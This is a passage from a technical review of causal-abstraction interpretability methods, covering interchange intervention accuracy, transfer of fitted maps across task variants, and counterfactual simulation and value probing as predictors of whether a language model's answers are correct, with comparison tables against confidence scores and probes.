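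Even this may be too generous, because a subspace with no information about language could give the same results. Exchanging the language variable between two cities that share a language should leave the answer unchanged, so such a subspace would pass nearly every test within a language group and fail between groups, as this one did. The search separated the English-speaking cities first and the Spanish-speaking ones next, which would also happen if those were the two most common languages in the sample.

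The same problem affects one group in the logic task. When "A and B" is true, the answer is always true, so no swap within that group should change the answer. The entity-binding result is stronger because most swaps in its main group had to produce a different name. It would help to report each group's IIA separately for the swaps that should change the answer, or to compare it with the IIA of a random subspace.

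### Moving a fitted map to new wordings

These experiments sorted inputs that all had the same form. A more direct test for task variants is to fit a map on one form of the task, freeze it and apply it to another. Wu and colleagues did this with Alpaca in 2023:

| Change to the PriceTag prompt | Alpaca's accuracy | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Different price bounds | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.94 → 0.95 |
| Irrelevant text at the start | 0.85 → 0.84 | 0.86 → 0.83 |
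| "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" | 0.85 → 0.84 | 0.86 → 0.83 |

In the first test, they fitted a map for the lower-bound check with bounds of $5.49 and $8.49, then applied it with bounds of $2.51 and $5.51. The IIA did not fall. In the other two tests it fell by three points, although the paper's text gives the drops as 2% and 1%.

When the answers were "True" and "False", the map transferred well at most sites but poorly in the last few layers at the end of the prompt, where the network is computing its output word. An earlier site is therefore safer if a variant might change the form of the answer.

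The researchers ran the same tests on a map fitted to a network with random weights. This map had reached an IIA of up to 69%, about the same as always giving the most common label (66%). Its IIA fell to 0% on every transfer test, so these tests can also detect maps that rely on accidental structure.

All three changes barely affected Alpaca's accuracy, so they were much milder than the variants that Huang and colleagues chose. Wu and colleagues also separately tested 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered incorrectly. The best IIA was 0.71 on these and 0.88 on prompts it answered correctly. Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca handles both kinds of prompt in the same way and narrowly misses the right answer on some. But on a yes/no task, a wrong answer already matches the counterfactual label whenever the swap should reverse the right answer, so some of the successful swaps on these prompts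 may not depend on the map. The gap in IIA is still encouraging for correctness prediction, which depends on swap results differing between right and wrong answers.

### Moving a map between languages

A change of language is a harder test. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) fitted single directions for three grammatical constructions in one language and applied them in others. They used four models and fifteen languages, though not every construction exists in every language.

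One construction, tested in seven European languages, is the filler-gap dependency. After "I know that she saw", the sentence still needs an object, so "the" is a likely next word. After "I know what she saw", "what" is already the object, so the sentence can end. Copying the activations' component along the right direction from the second sentence into the first should make the network assign a higher probability to a full stop. If a direction fitted in English has the same effect in Italian, the two languages probably share part of the mechanism.

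Directions fitted in one language and applied in another had significantly larger effects than directions fitted for a different construction. They also affected the correct word pairs much more than arbitrary pairs such as "dog" and "give". But their effects were weaker than in the original language, and the relative drop was largest for filler-gap sentences. In the original language, the filler-gap directions worked much better than the directions for other constructions did, but in other languages they worked only about as well.

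The effect also declined with grammatical distance between the languages. For filler-gap sentences, the score fell by 0.54 at the word "what" or "that", and by 1.04 at the verb, for each additional standard deviation of distance. The score is the log odds-ratio that Arora and colleagues used, which doesn't measure how often the network's answer would change.

Boguraev and colleagues also replaced the words to be predicted, for example using "a" and a comma instead of "the" and a full stop. The filler-gap directions still outperformed those from other constructions, but their advantage over arbitrary word pairs was no longer significant at most positions. The researchers attribute this to the small number of languages and to how they scaled the scores. Another possibility is that the directions partly encode the particular words used to fit them.

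### When the method stays the same but the units change

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. One causal model converts both lengths to a common unit and compares them. Another compares the numbers and the units separately, using base-10 logarithms, and adds the results. In this example, 110 is larger than 1.2 by 1.96 on the log scale, and a metre is larger than a centimetre by 2, so 1.2 m is larger than 110 cm by 0.04.

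Both causal models always give the right answer. In one 4-billion-parameter model, the separate comparisons had an IIA of 0.89 on a matched set of swaps, compared with 0.81 for conversion to a common unit. The separate comparisons also had the higher IIA with two word orders and five sets of units, including mixtures of metric and imperial. Sasaki and colleagues report a separate IIA for each condition, but not how much it drops when a map fitted in one condition is applied in another, so their results show that the causal model holds across these conditions but not that any single fitted map does.

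The network seems to carry out the second method only roughly. For pairs of quantities within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, where accuracy was lowest, the true ratio explained only 2% of the variation in the network's preferences. Two simple comparisons, which number was larger and which unit was larger, explained 76%. New units can therefore cause errors even when the network's method stays the same, because they can produce more cases in which the two comparisons conflict.

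### A changed method or a narrow map

When a map fails on a task variant, the network may have switched to a different method. It may also compute the same variable as before but store it at another site or along another direction, in which case the map was too narrow. (The risk of a narrow map grows with non-linear maps, which can fit the names used in training and fail on others.)

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, by Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), shows that a map can hold on one dataset and fail on similar ones. In the task, a text refers to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she", and leaves a blank for the technician's pronoun. A network might fill the blank by using the pronoun given for the technician, the most recent pronoun, or the stereotypical "he". The researchers built three datasets from similar sentences. In each, a different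 pair of these methods gives the same pronoun for the source. In Gemma-2 9B, a map for the most recent pronoun had an IIA of 0.99 on one dataset, 0.12 on another and 0.00 on the third.

Training a new map on the variant can help explain such a failure. When Trinley and colleagues trained a map for the most recent pronoun on the third dataset, its IIA was 1.00. This suggests that the network had the variable and the first map missed it. The comparison is imperfect, because on the first dataset the new map did worse than the frozen one (0.70 against 0.99).

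A researcher could apply the same idea to a reworded task as follows:

1. Fit a new map on variant prompts that the network answers correctly, and search nearby layers and tokens as well as the original site.
2. If the new map succeeds, fit it to arbitrary labels too, as a control.
3. Fit one map to both forms of the task, with some swaps from original prompts into variants and some in the other direction. If this works, the two forms share the variable and the first map was too narrow.
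4. If no map works, test other causal models on inputs for which they predict different answers, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did. If one of them succeeds on the variant but not on the original form, the network has probably changed its method.

If every causal model fails, the reason remains unknown. The network may use a non-linear encoding or an untested method, or it may combine several methods and only shift their relative weights. For the pronoun task, a combination of all three methods accounted for 91% to 99.5% of the models' answers, and no single method did as well.

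The two explanations have different consequences for counterfactual simulation, which treats a failed swap as a warning that the answer may be wrong. A map that holds only on a narrow range of inputs flags some correct answers as suspect, and if it fails on nearly every variant prompt, its scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Fitting the map on several wordings should reduce this problem. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) takes a similar approach in a more theoretical setting, learning maps that must hold across a range of nearby input distributions.

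If the network has changed its method, a better map for the old variable won't help. The warning is useful only if the new method makes more mistakes, which a researcher can check by grading a small sample of the network's answers on the variant. The same sample can supply the correctly answered prompts needed to fit a new map. Huang and colleagues' predictors use no labels from the variants, so they can't include this check.

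## Turning the map into a prediction

Huang and colleagues devised two ways to use a fitted subspace to estimate whether the model's output on a test input is correct. Counterfactual simulation copies the variable's value from the test input into the model's activations on other inputs and checks the resulting outputs. Value probing only reads the variable and measures how clearly it takes one value rather than another. Both use the subspace that DAS found on the original form of the task.

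### Counterfactual simulation

The test input serves as the source, and the bases come from the verified set. In the simplest causal models, such as RAVEL's, the input determines one variable and that variable determines the answer. The procedure is then as follows:

1. Run the model on the test input, and record its answer and the activation at the variable's site.
2. Draw $k$ inputs from the verified set that the model answered correctly.
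3. Run the model on each of these, but replace the part of the activation in the variable's subspace with the test input's.
4. Count how often the model gives the same answer as it gave to the test input, and divide by $k$.

Suppose $k$ is 8 and the model answers "Japan" when a prompt asks for Kyoto's country. We copy the country variable from this prompt into eight verified prompts about cities such as Lima and Cairo. If the model then answers "Japan" to all eight, the score is 8/8 = 1.0. Suppose another prompt begins with two example cities in Suriname and then asks about Porto, and the model answers "Suriname". If the model answers "Suriname" to only three of the eight verified prompts after the swap, the score is 3/8 = 0.375, so the method ranks this answer as less likely to be correct.

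The expected answer is the model's own answer, whether right or wrong. The method therefore tests whether that answer follows from the variable alone. In the Porto example it mostly doesn't, so something else in the prompt, perhaps the two example cities, must have contributed. Huang and colleagues assume that a consistently right model has a systematic solution, and that an answer produced another way is less trustworthy. Such an answer can still be right, in which case the low score is a false alarm.

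Some matches are uninformative because the model already gives the expected answer on the base without a swap. If half the bases in a yes/no task normally give yes, a subspace that carried no information would score about 0.5 on every test input. In RAVEL, which has many countries, it would score close to 0. Choosing bases whose normal answer differs from the expected one would make every swap informative.

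The number of bases also limits precision. With eight bases, an input whose swaps succeed half the time in the long run will usually score from 0.25 to 0.75. Campos and colleagues used the same 16 bases for every test input in their study of code judging. Drawing the bases from different programming problems changed the AUC-ROC of the one map they checked by at most 0.01.

### What the score estimates

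If the network followed the causal model exactly, its answer $Y$ would depend on the input $X$ only through the variable $V$:

$$P(Y = y \mid X = x) = P(Y = y \mid V = v),$$

where $v$ is the variable's value on input $x$. In practice the background variables, $B$, also affect the answer. A single swap combines the test input's $v$ with one base's background $b$, so it estimates $P(Y = y \mid V = v, B = b)$. To get a probability that depends on $V$ alone, we average over backgrounds:

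$$P(Y \mid V) = \sum_b P(Y \mid V, b)\,P(b \mid V) = \sum_b P(Y \mid V, b)\,P(b) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} P(Y \mid V, b_i).$$

The second step replaces $P(b \mid V)$ with $P(b)$, which is valid only if the variable and the background are independent. Huang and colleagues justify this on the grounds that they draw the two independently. This is true of the swaps, because they choose the bases without regard to the test input. It isn't true of ordinary prompts, where the value "Japan" always occurs with a background that contains a Japanese city. The score therefore estimates what the model would output if someone set the variable to $v$ and drew the background at random from $P(b)$.

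Using independent backgrounds makes the test more informative. For example, a network might compute the country entirely from the background, and the subspace we test might have no effect. If we averaged only over the backgrounds that naturally occur with "Japan", the network would always output "Japan" and the subspace would get a perfect score. With independent backgrounds, it would score about 0.01, because only 34 of RAVEL's 3,125 cities are in Japan.

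The background prompts are also in the original form, which the model is known to handle. If a reworded prompt causes the model to make a mistake after it has computed the right value, that value will still produce the right answer in the background prompts. The model's actual answer to the reworded prompt won't match, so the score will correctly be low.

However, a swap can also fail because it creates one of the unnatural activations that Grant and colleagues describe. If this lowers the scores of right and wrong answers equally, it has little effect on AUC-ROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. AUC-ROC falls if the swaps become so unreliable that right answers no longer reliably score higher than wrong ones.

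### Scoring with probabilities or parsed answers

Huang and colleagues score the swaps in two ways. The first uses the probabilities of the first $n$ tokens of the expected answer, $y_1, \ldots, y_n$:

$$\text{token score} = -\frac{1}{kn}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_i(y_t),$$

where $p_i(y_t)$ is the probability of token $y_t$ after the swap into base $i$. This is a cross-entropy, so a lower score means that the answer is more likely to be correct. Its sign has to be reversed before it can rank answers from least to most trustworthy.

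The second way is the one in the Kyoto example. A parsing rule extracts an answer from the generated text, and the score is the share of bases that give the expected answer:

$$\text{parsed score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[\text{answer}_i = \text{expected answer}\big].$$

The token score can be computed without knowing the output format, but it penalises differences in wording. In PriceTag, one answer might begin "Yes, the item costs" and another "The price is between", even though both express the same decision. Parsing the answers avoids this, but someone has to write the rules for it.

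The token score also averages logarithms, so one very low probability can outweigh many high ones. Campos and colleagues average the probabilities themselves, which is closer to the derivation above. The following invented examples use eight bases and one-token answers:

| Probability of the expected answer | Parsed score | Token score (lower is better) | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 in all eight | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
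| 0.9 in seven, 0.0001 in one | 0.875 | 1.24 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 in three, 0.2 in five | 0.375 | 1.05 | 0.46 |

The token score ranks the second input below the third, although seven of its eight swaps succeeded. The other two scores rank it above.

### Labels for larger causal models

In the name task (IOI), copying the model's own answer as the label would not work, because the variable is a position and the base contains different names. Huang and colleagues instead set the position in the causal model to the test input's value and work out what the base's answer should become. If the base's names are $a$ and $b$, in that order, the label is

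$$y = \begin{cases} a & \text{if the copied position is first,} \\ b & \text{if it is second.} \end{cases}$$

The variant with Chinese names uses the names of ancient poets. Suppose the prompt says that Li Bai and Du Fu were working at a shop and Du Fu decided to give someone a book, and the model answers "Li Bai". This is the first name, so the position is "first". In the base prompt, Anna and Paul were working and Anna gives the book, so the normal answer is "Paul". After the swap, the answer should be "Anna", the first name in the base prompt.

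Here we inferred the position from the model's answer. Huang and colleagues also allow it to come from the test input, by checking which name occurs only once. But this amounts to working out the right answer, after which one could simply compare it with the model's. The two kinds of label also detect different errors. If the variable has a clear value, the scores should be:

| Copied position | Model's answer | Score with label from the answer | Score with label from the input |
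|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows the position (right) | High | High |
| Wrong | Follows the position (wrong) | High | Low |
| Right | Contradicts the position (wrong) | Low | High |
| Wrong | Contradicts the position (right) | Low | Low |

The method misses errors in computing the position when its labels come from the model's answer, and errors that occur after the position has been computed correctly when its labels come from the input. Counterfactual simulation separates right and wrong answers almost perfectly on this task, but the choice of labels determines what that result shows about the errors.

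PriceTag has two variables: whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound. Huang and colleagues test each one separately, treating the other as background. Changing one variable can change the base's answer only if the other is true. For example, with bounds of 3 and 8 and a price of 9, only the upper-bound variable is false. If the model answered yes to the test input, both variables should be true for that input, and copying the upper-bound variable from it into the base should change the base's answer from no to yes.

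A test answer of no doesn't show which check failed, so Huang and colleagues use the swaps to infer the two values. For instance, if copying the test input's value for "above the lower bound" into a base that normally gives yes changes the answer to no, the price in the test input was presumably too low. If the network skipped the upper-bound check in that case, there is no second value to test.

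### Value probing

Value probing replaces the swaps with a linear classifier. Huang and colleagues train it on verified inputs to predict the variable's value from the activation's coordinates in the subspace. In RAVEL, each country is a class. For a test input, the classifier assigns a probability to every class, and the score is the highest of these:

$$\text{score} = \max_i \tau_i(z),$$

where $z$ stands for the test input's coordinates and $\tau_i(z)$ for the probability of class $i$. The classifier learns to recognise the variable's values, so it doesn't need examples of wrong answers. A correctness probe, by contrast, learns directly from answers marked right or wrong.

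Take a one-dimensional subspace for "below the upper bound", in which true inputs cluster around a coordinate of 2 and false ones around −2. Suppose that training gives

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.5z}}.$$

A test input at $z = 2$ has a probability of 0.95 of being true, so its score is 0.95. At $z = -2$ the probability of true is 0.05, and the score is again 0.95 because false is now the more likely class. At $z = 0.2$ the probabilities are 0.57 and 0.43, so the score is 0.57. With two classes, the score is always at least 0.5.

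The value probing score doesn't depend on the model's answer. If the variable is clearly true but the model's answer contradicts it, the score is still high. Counterfactual simulation would detect the contradiction if its label came from the model's answer.

### Values between the classes and beyond them

Huang and colleagues expect low confidence when an activation falls between classes or outside the region that the classes enclose.

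PriceTag shows how the first could arise. The model's site is the whole-number part of the price, so the activation there can't depend on the decimals that follow. If the upper bound is 8.50 and the price is 8.20, the network has processed only the "8" of the price at that site, which doesn't determine whether the price is low enough. The activation may well lie between true and false, and the model is probably also more likely to make a mistake on such close comparisons.

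The second situation produces a low score less reliably. A linear classifier's confidence depends on which side of its boundaries an activation lies and how far from them, so confidence usually increases as the activation moves away from all the training examples. In the example above, a coordinate of 8 gets a score above 0.9999, although the verified inputs cluster around 2 and −2. An activation outside the region gets a low score only if it also lies near a boundary between the leading classes.

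*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a more general version of this result for classifiers that divide the space into regions and apply a linear function in each. An ordinary linear classifier is the special case with one region. Under a mild condition, confidence approaches 1 as the input moves farther away in almost any direction. Dividing the classifier's outputs by a fixed temperature, a common way to reduce overconfidence, doesn't prevent this.

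A classifier based on distance behaves differently. Suppose that we give each class a score of $3e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance from the class's centre, and convert the two scores into probabilities in the usual way:

| Coordinate | Linear classifier's confidence | Distance-based classifier's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (typical of true) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 (between the classes) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
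| 8 (far from both) | Above 0.99 | 0.50 |

Hein and colleagues proved that distance-based classifiers of this kind assign nearly equal probabilities to the classes far from their training data. Huang and colleagues allow any kind of classifier in principle, so value probing could use a distance-based one. Whether this would help depends on how often task variants push activations far outside their normal range. The theorem doesn't show whether it would, because it describes what happens as the distance grows without limit.

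### Data needs and computing cost

Huang and colleagues compare the two methods with a confidence score, which uses the probabilities of the model's own output, and with a correctness probe. The table gives the cost in forward passes, where $N$ is the number of tokens generated and $k$ is the number of bases:

| Method | What the researcher has to fit | Needs marked wrong answers | Forward passes per test input |
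|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | Nothing | No | $N$ |
| Correctness probe | A classifier | Yes | 0.5 to $N$ |
| Counterfactual simulation | The subspace | No | $N \times k$ |
| Value probing | The subspace and a classifier | No | $0.5N$ |

The factor of 0.5 is presumably there because reading an activation halfway through the network requires running only the first half of its layers. All the sites that Huang and colleagues chose are in the prompt, so value probing could produce a score before the model writes anything. Counterfactual simulation has to wait for the model's answer if it takes its label from that answer. With 98 tokens, as in PriceTag, eight bases require 784 passes for each variable, in addition to the run on the test input. Huang and colleagues did not apply the method to a 70-billion-parameter Llama because of the computation it would require.

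The claim that neither method needs wrong answers holds only for fitting the subspace and scoring test inputs. Choosing the site and dimension by AUC-ROC does require wrong answers, so a researcher without any would have to use another measure, most obviously IIA.

IIA is only a partial substitute. Huang and colleagues found that subspaces with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some subspaces in early layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the network computes their values easily whether or not its final answer is right.

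Campos and colleagues saw a more severe version of this problem in gpt-oss-20b. They fitted subspaces for the model's verdict on a program and tested value probing on programs in other languages. In layers 17 to 21, swaps changed the verdict as intended in 91% to 95% of cases, but value probing had an AUC-ROC of only 0.52 to 0.58, no better than with random subspaces. So a subspace can control a verdict without containing much information about whether the verdict is right. In layers 11 and 13, where swaps worked in only 54% to 64% of cases, value probing reached an AUC-ROC of 0.56 to 0.68.

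The same study suggests that the extra passes aren't always worthwhile. In Qwen3-Coder-30B, both methods averaged 0.728 when the programming language changed. In gpt-oss, counterfactual simulation scored 0.691 and value probing 0.646, but the results for counterfactual simulation varied widely between splits of the data. In Huang and colleagues' tasks, value probing was usually weaker, possibly because of a difference in the causal variables. In the code study, the variable is the verdict itself, so the model's answer is unlikely to contradict it. In the name task, the network still has to use the position to retrieve a name, and a swap tests that step too.

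### Confident, systematic errors

Both methods can miss an error if the variable has a clear but wrong value. Suppose a model has learned that Almaty, a city in Kazakhstan, is in Kyrgyzstan. When we copy Almaty's country variable into eight verified prompts, the model answers "Kyrgyzstan" all eight times, and counterfactual simulation gives the error a perfect score. Value probing also gives a high score, because the activation looks like the activation for any city in Kyrgyzstan.

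The published AUC-ROC scores limit how common such errors can be in a particular test. If a share $q$ of the wrong answers had the same distribution of scores as right answers, AUC-ROC could be at most $1 - q/2$, because comparing one of these errors with a right answer would rank the two correctly only half the time. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.93 on the Suriname variant of RAVEL, so at most about 14% of the errors there can have had the same score distribution as right answers. That limit doesn't carry over to other tasks or models.

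Many error detectors have a similar weakness because they ask a model the same question several times and treat agreement as a sign of correctness. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied consistent errors, in which 15 random samples all repeated the model's original wrong answer. For Llama-3.1 8B on science questions, a detector that measures disagreement had an AUC-ROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors but 0.46 on consistent ones. A probe of the model's activations had a smaller drop, from 0.92 to 0.79. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more.

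Reasoning may make the problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, without changing their weights. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match, for both models and on all five benchmarks. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51.

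This evidence applies to counterfactual simulation only by analogy, because the method varies the background rather than the random choice of words. But both approaches measure how consistently an answer recurs, so a wrong value that the model computes reliably will pass either test.

A second model can help, since models often make different errors. Llama-3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Tan and colleagues raised the AUC-ROC on Llama-3.1 8B's consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87 by adding a probe of another model's activations. In counterfactual simulation, one could similarly check the variable's value against an outside source, such as a second model or a database of cities.

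### Predicting the answer itself

A correctness score shows how far to trust an answer but doesn't predict what the answer will be. In value probing, a classifier identifies the variable's most likely value, but the score doesn't include that value. A researcher could keep it and apply the causal model's output rule to predict the answer. In the name task, the value "first" and the names Li Bai and Du Fu give the prediction "Li Bai". In PriceTag, the researcher would need a classifier for each check and would predict yes if both checks were classified as true. For simple chains, the researcher could instead use counterfactual simulation and predict the answer that the model gives for most bases after the swap.

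These predictions are only as complete as the causal model. In UnlearnHP, the refusal variable can predict that the model will name a book, but not which one. The method would also predict "Portugal" for Porto if the country variable held that value, even though the model answers "Suriname". Predicting "Suriname" would require another variable for the influence of the example cities, and a rule for which influence prevails. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' combined model of how networks search a list has this form, with weights for three competing mechanisms.

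Catching a model's errors requires an estimate of the right answer as well as a prediction of the model's answer. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained one probe to read the digit the model would output and another to read the correct digit from the same activations, then used both to detect errors. This method can catch a confident mistake if the activations also contain the right answer, but training the second probe requires correct answers. If the model has stored only the wrong country for Almaty, its activations may not contain the right one.

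## Comparison with baseline predictors on five tasks

Counterfactual simulation needs a causal model, a fitted subspace and many extra passes through the network, so it is worth using only if it outperforms predictors that need less computation. Huang and colleagues compared counterfactual simulation and value probing with two established kinds of predictor, confidence scores and correctness probes.

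### The baselines

A confidence score is the average log-probability of some of the tokens in the model's output:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\log c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$ and $S$ is the set of tokens that count. Huang and colleagues tried two versions. One counts the first $n$ tokens of the output. The other counts only the tokens that express the answer, which in PriceTag means "yes" or "no" in any capitalisation. An MMLU answer is a single letter, so there the two versions give the same score.

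They also computed each version at two temperatures. The network gives every possible next token a raw score, and dividing these scores by a temperature $T$ before converting them to probabilities makes the probabilities more even when $T$ is above 1. AUC-ROC depends only on the order of the scores, so one might expect temperature not to matter. But it can change the order. Suppose that in one output the chosen token leads a single rival by 1 point, and in another it leads 1,000 rivals by 9 points each:

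| | Probability at $T=1$ | Probability at $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| One close rival | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 distant rivals | 0.89 | 0.08 |

At the higher temperature, the many unlikely tokens together have most of the probability, and the second output goes from looking more certain to far less certain.

Huang and colleagues trained correctness probes, which learn from activations labelled right or wrong, in three places. The first set uses the last token of the prompt, which is the usual choice because the network begins its answer from there. The second uses background variables, which here are features of the prompt that the causal model treats as irrelevant, such as the currency symbol in PriceTag. (This is a wider sense than "the rest of the activation at the variable's site".) The third uses the site of the causal variable. These probes aren't a true baseline, since placing them requires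 the causal analysis, but they help separate the value of knowing the site from the value of the swaps.

### What AUC-ROC measures

Suppose counterfactual simulation with eight bases scores three right answers 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5, and two wrong answers 0.625 and 0.25. AUC-ROC is the fraction of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher, counting ties as half. The right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs here, all except 0.5 against 0.625, so AUC-ROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

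AUC-ROC depends only on the order of a predictor's scores, so it is comparable across predictors with different scales, such as log-probabilities and shares of successful swaps. It doesn't provide a threshold below which a user should distrust an answer.

AUC-ROC also doesn't depend on how common errors are. The test sets contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but the model gets only 9% of PriceTag questions wrong when they use lira signs. If a cut-off catches 80% of errors and also flags 20% of right answers, 80% of the answers it flags in a balanced test set are wrong. Among 1,000 ordinary answers to the lira questions, it would flag 72 of the 90 errors and 182 of the 910 right answers, so only 28% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

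### Results on the original tasks

The scores below, from Huang and colleagues, are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over the three samples of data. The best score in each column is in bold, and the last column is the unweighted average of the five tasks.

| Predictor | PriceTag | IOI | RAVEL | MMLU | UnlearnHP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, first tokens, $T=1$ | 0.793 | 0.935 | 0.796 | **0.810** | 0.682 | 0.803 |
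| Confidence, first tokens, $T=2$ | 0.804 | 0.900 | 0.836 | 0.795 | 0.668 | 0.801 |
| Confidence, answer tokens, $T=1$ | 0.498 | 0.928 | 0.795 | **0.810** | 0.664 | 0.739 |
| Confidence, answer tokens, $T=2$ | 0.498 | 0.870 | 0.679 | 0.795 | 0.657 | 0.700 |
| Probe, background variables | 0.595 | 0.737 | 0.859 | 0.762 | 0.721 | 0.735 |
| Probe, last prompt token | **0.955** | 0.822 | 0.895 | 0.804 | **0.940** | 0.883 |
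| Probe, causal variable's site | **0.955** | 0.914 | 0.895 | 0.804 | **0.940** | 0.902 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.804 | 0.603 | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| Counterfactual simulation, token score | 0.790 | **0.999** | **0.924** | 0.785 | 0.727 | 0.845 |
| Counterfactual simulation, parsed score | 0.907 | **0.999** | 0.908 | 0.785 | 0.919 | **0.904** |

On familiar prompts, the causal analysis adds little except on IOI. An ordinary probe on the last prompt token averages 0.883, two points below counterfactual simulation, and beats it on PriceTag, MMLU and UnlearnHP. On IOI, counterfactual simulation separates right and wrong answers almost perfectly, far better than any other method.

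Confidence scores do well when the form of the answer is tightly constrained. In MMLU, the probability of the letter "B" is the probability of answering B, but in free text, the probability of a decision is spread over all the ways to express it. If a model is 95% sure of "yes" but has ten equally likely ways to begin its reply, each beginning has a probability of 9.5%. A model that is 60% sure but always begins the same way gives that beginning 60%, so the less certain model looks more confident. Huang and colleagues attribute the weak results on open-ended outputs to the lack of a principled way to assign probabilities to events in free text.

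The answer-token score counts only "yes" and "no", but it is still at chance on PriceTag (0.498). This is probably because Llama often reasons before it states its decision. By then the preceding text determines the next word, so the model gives that word a high probability even if the reasoning was wrong.

Huang and colleagues also conclude that tasks based on memorised facts, such as RAVEL and MMLU, favour confidence scores. The table supports this only weakly. On MMLU, confidence leads the probes by less than a point. On RAVEL, its best score is 0.836, below both the probes (0.895) and counterfactual simulation (0.924).

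### Results on the ten variants

The differences are larger when the prompts change. The next table uses the parsed score for counterfactual simulation. For confidence, it gives the first-token score at $T=1$ and, separately, the best of the four confidence scores on each variant. Where the last column gives a bound instead of a score, the bound follows from the method's rank on that variant.

| Variant | Confidence, first tokens | Best confidence score | Probe, background | Probe, last token | Probe, causal site | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
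|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, lira signs | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.556 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| PriceTag, typos | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.597 | 0.840 | 0.862 | 0.870 | over 0.870 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.541 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| IOI, story | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.749 | 0.444 | 0.665 | 0.805 | over 0.805 |
| RAVEL, Japanese labels | 0.874 | 0.908 | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
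| RAVEL, Suriname examples | 0.693 | 0.739 | 0.837 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, new labels | 0.707 | 0.761 | 0.729 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.777 | under 0.784 |
| MMLU, fifth option | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, longer passages | 0.626 | 0.931 | 0.656 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded | 0.739 | 0.739 | 0.660 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.772 |
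| Average | 0.723 | 0.767 | 0.684 | 0.714 | 0.781 | 0.745 | 0.862 |

Counterfactual simulation is best on eight of the ten variants. Probes beat it on MMLU with new labels, and the answer-token confidence score beats it on the longer UnlearnHP passages. Counterfactual simulation and the last-token probe have similar averages on the original tasks (0.904 and 0.883), but on the variants the average falls to 0.862 for counterfactual simulation and 0.714 for the probe.

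The reported average gain of 13.84% is a difference in percentage points of AUC-ROC. It matches the difference between 0.862 and 0.723, the average for the first-token confidence score, which has the best average of any single baseline. The relative improvement is about 19%.

The size of the gain depends on how one picks the baseline. A careful user would pick whichever did best on the original form of each task, which is the last-token probe for PriceTag, RAVEL and UnlearnHP, and first-token confidence for IOI and MMLU. These choices average 0.751 on the variants, which reduces the gain to 11 points. Someone who knew the best baseline for each variant in advance would reach 0.798, still 6 points below counterfactual simulation.

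Nobody has that knowledge in practice, and the results for the confidence scores show how much it matters. On UnlearnHP, the answer-token score at $T=1$ gets 0.931 with longer passages but 0.491 with the reworded prompt. The best temperature is just as hard to predict. On the original PriceTag prompts, $T=2$ is slightly better than $T=1$ for the first-token score (0.804 against 0.793), so a user might reasonably choose it. With lira signs, however, $T=2$ gets 0.498, no better than guessing, while $T=1$ gets 0.631.

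Some of counterfactual simulation's eight wins are narrow. On the reworded UnlearnHP prompt, it scores 0.772 and first-token confidence scores 0.739, but its score has a standard deviation of 0.056 over the three samples. On RAVEL with Suriname examples, it leads the probe at the causal site by 0.014, with a standard deviation of 0.029. Its advantage is clearest on IOI with Chinese names, where it leads the next-best method by 19 points, and on PriceTag with lira signs, where it leads by 8.

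Huang and colleagues state in their abstract that both their methods outperform predictors without causal features on altered prompts. Value probing does beat the best single baseline by about two points on average, but at least one baseline does better on six of the ten variants.

### A series with growing errors

The RAVEL variant with two example cities allows a more controlled comparison, because only the country of the examples changes. Huang and colleagues repeated it with seven countries:

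| Country of the two examples | Model's accuracy (%) | Confidence, $T=1$ | Confidence, $T=2$ | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89 | 0.903 | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| China | 88 | 0.860 | 0.902 | 0.916 |
| Italy | 87 | 0.893 | 0.911 | 0.929 |
| India | 85 | 0.876 | 0.911 | 0.928 |
| Zimbabwe | 82 | 0.866 | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78 | 0.789 | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72 | 0.693 | 0.739 | 0.931 |

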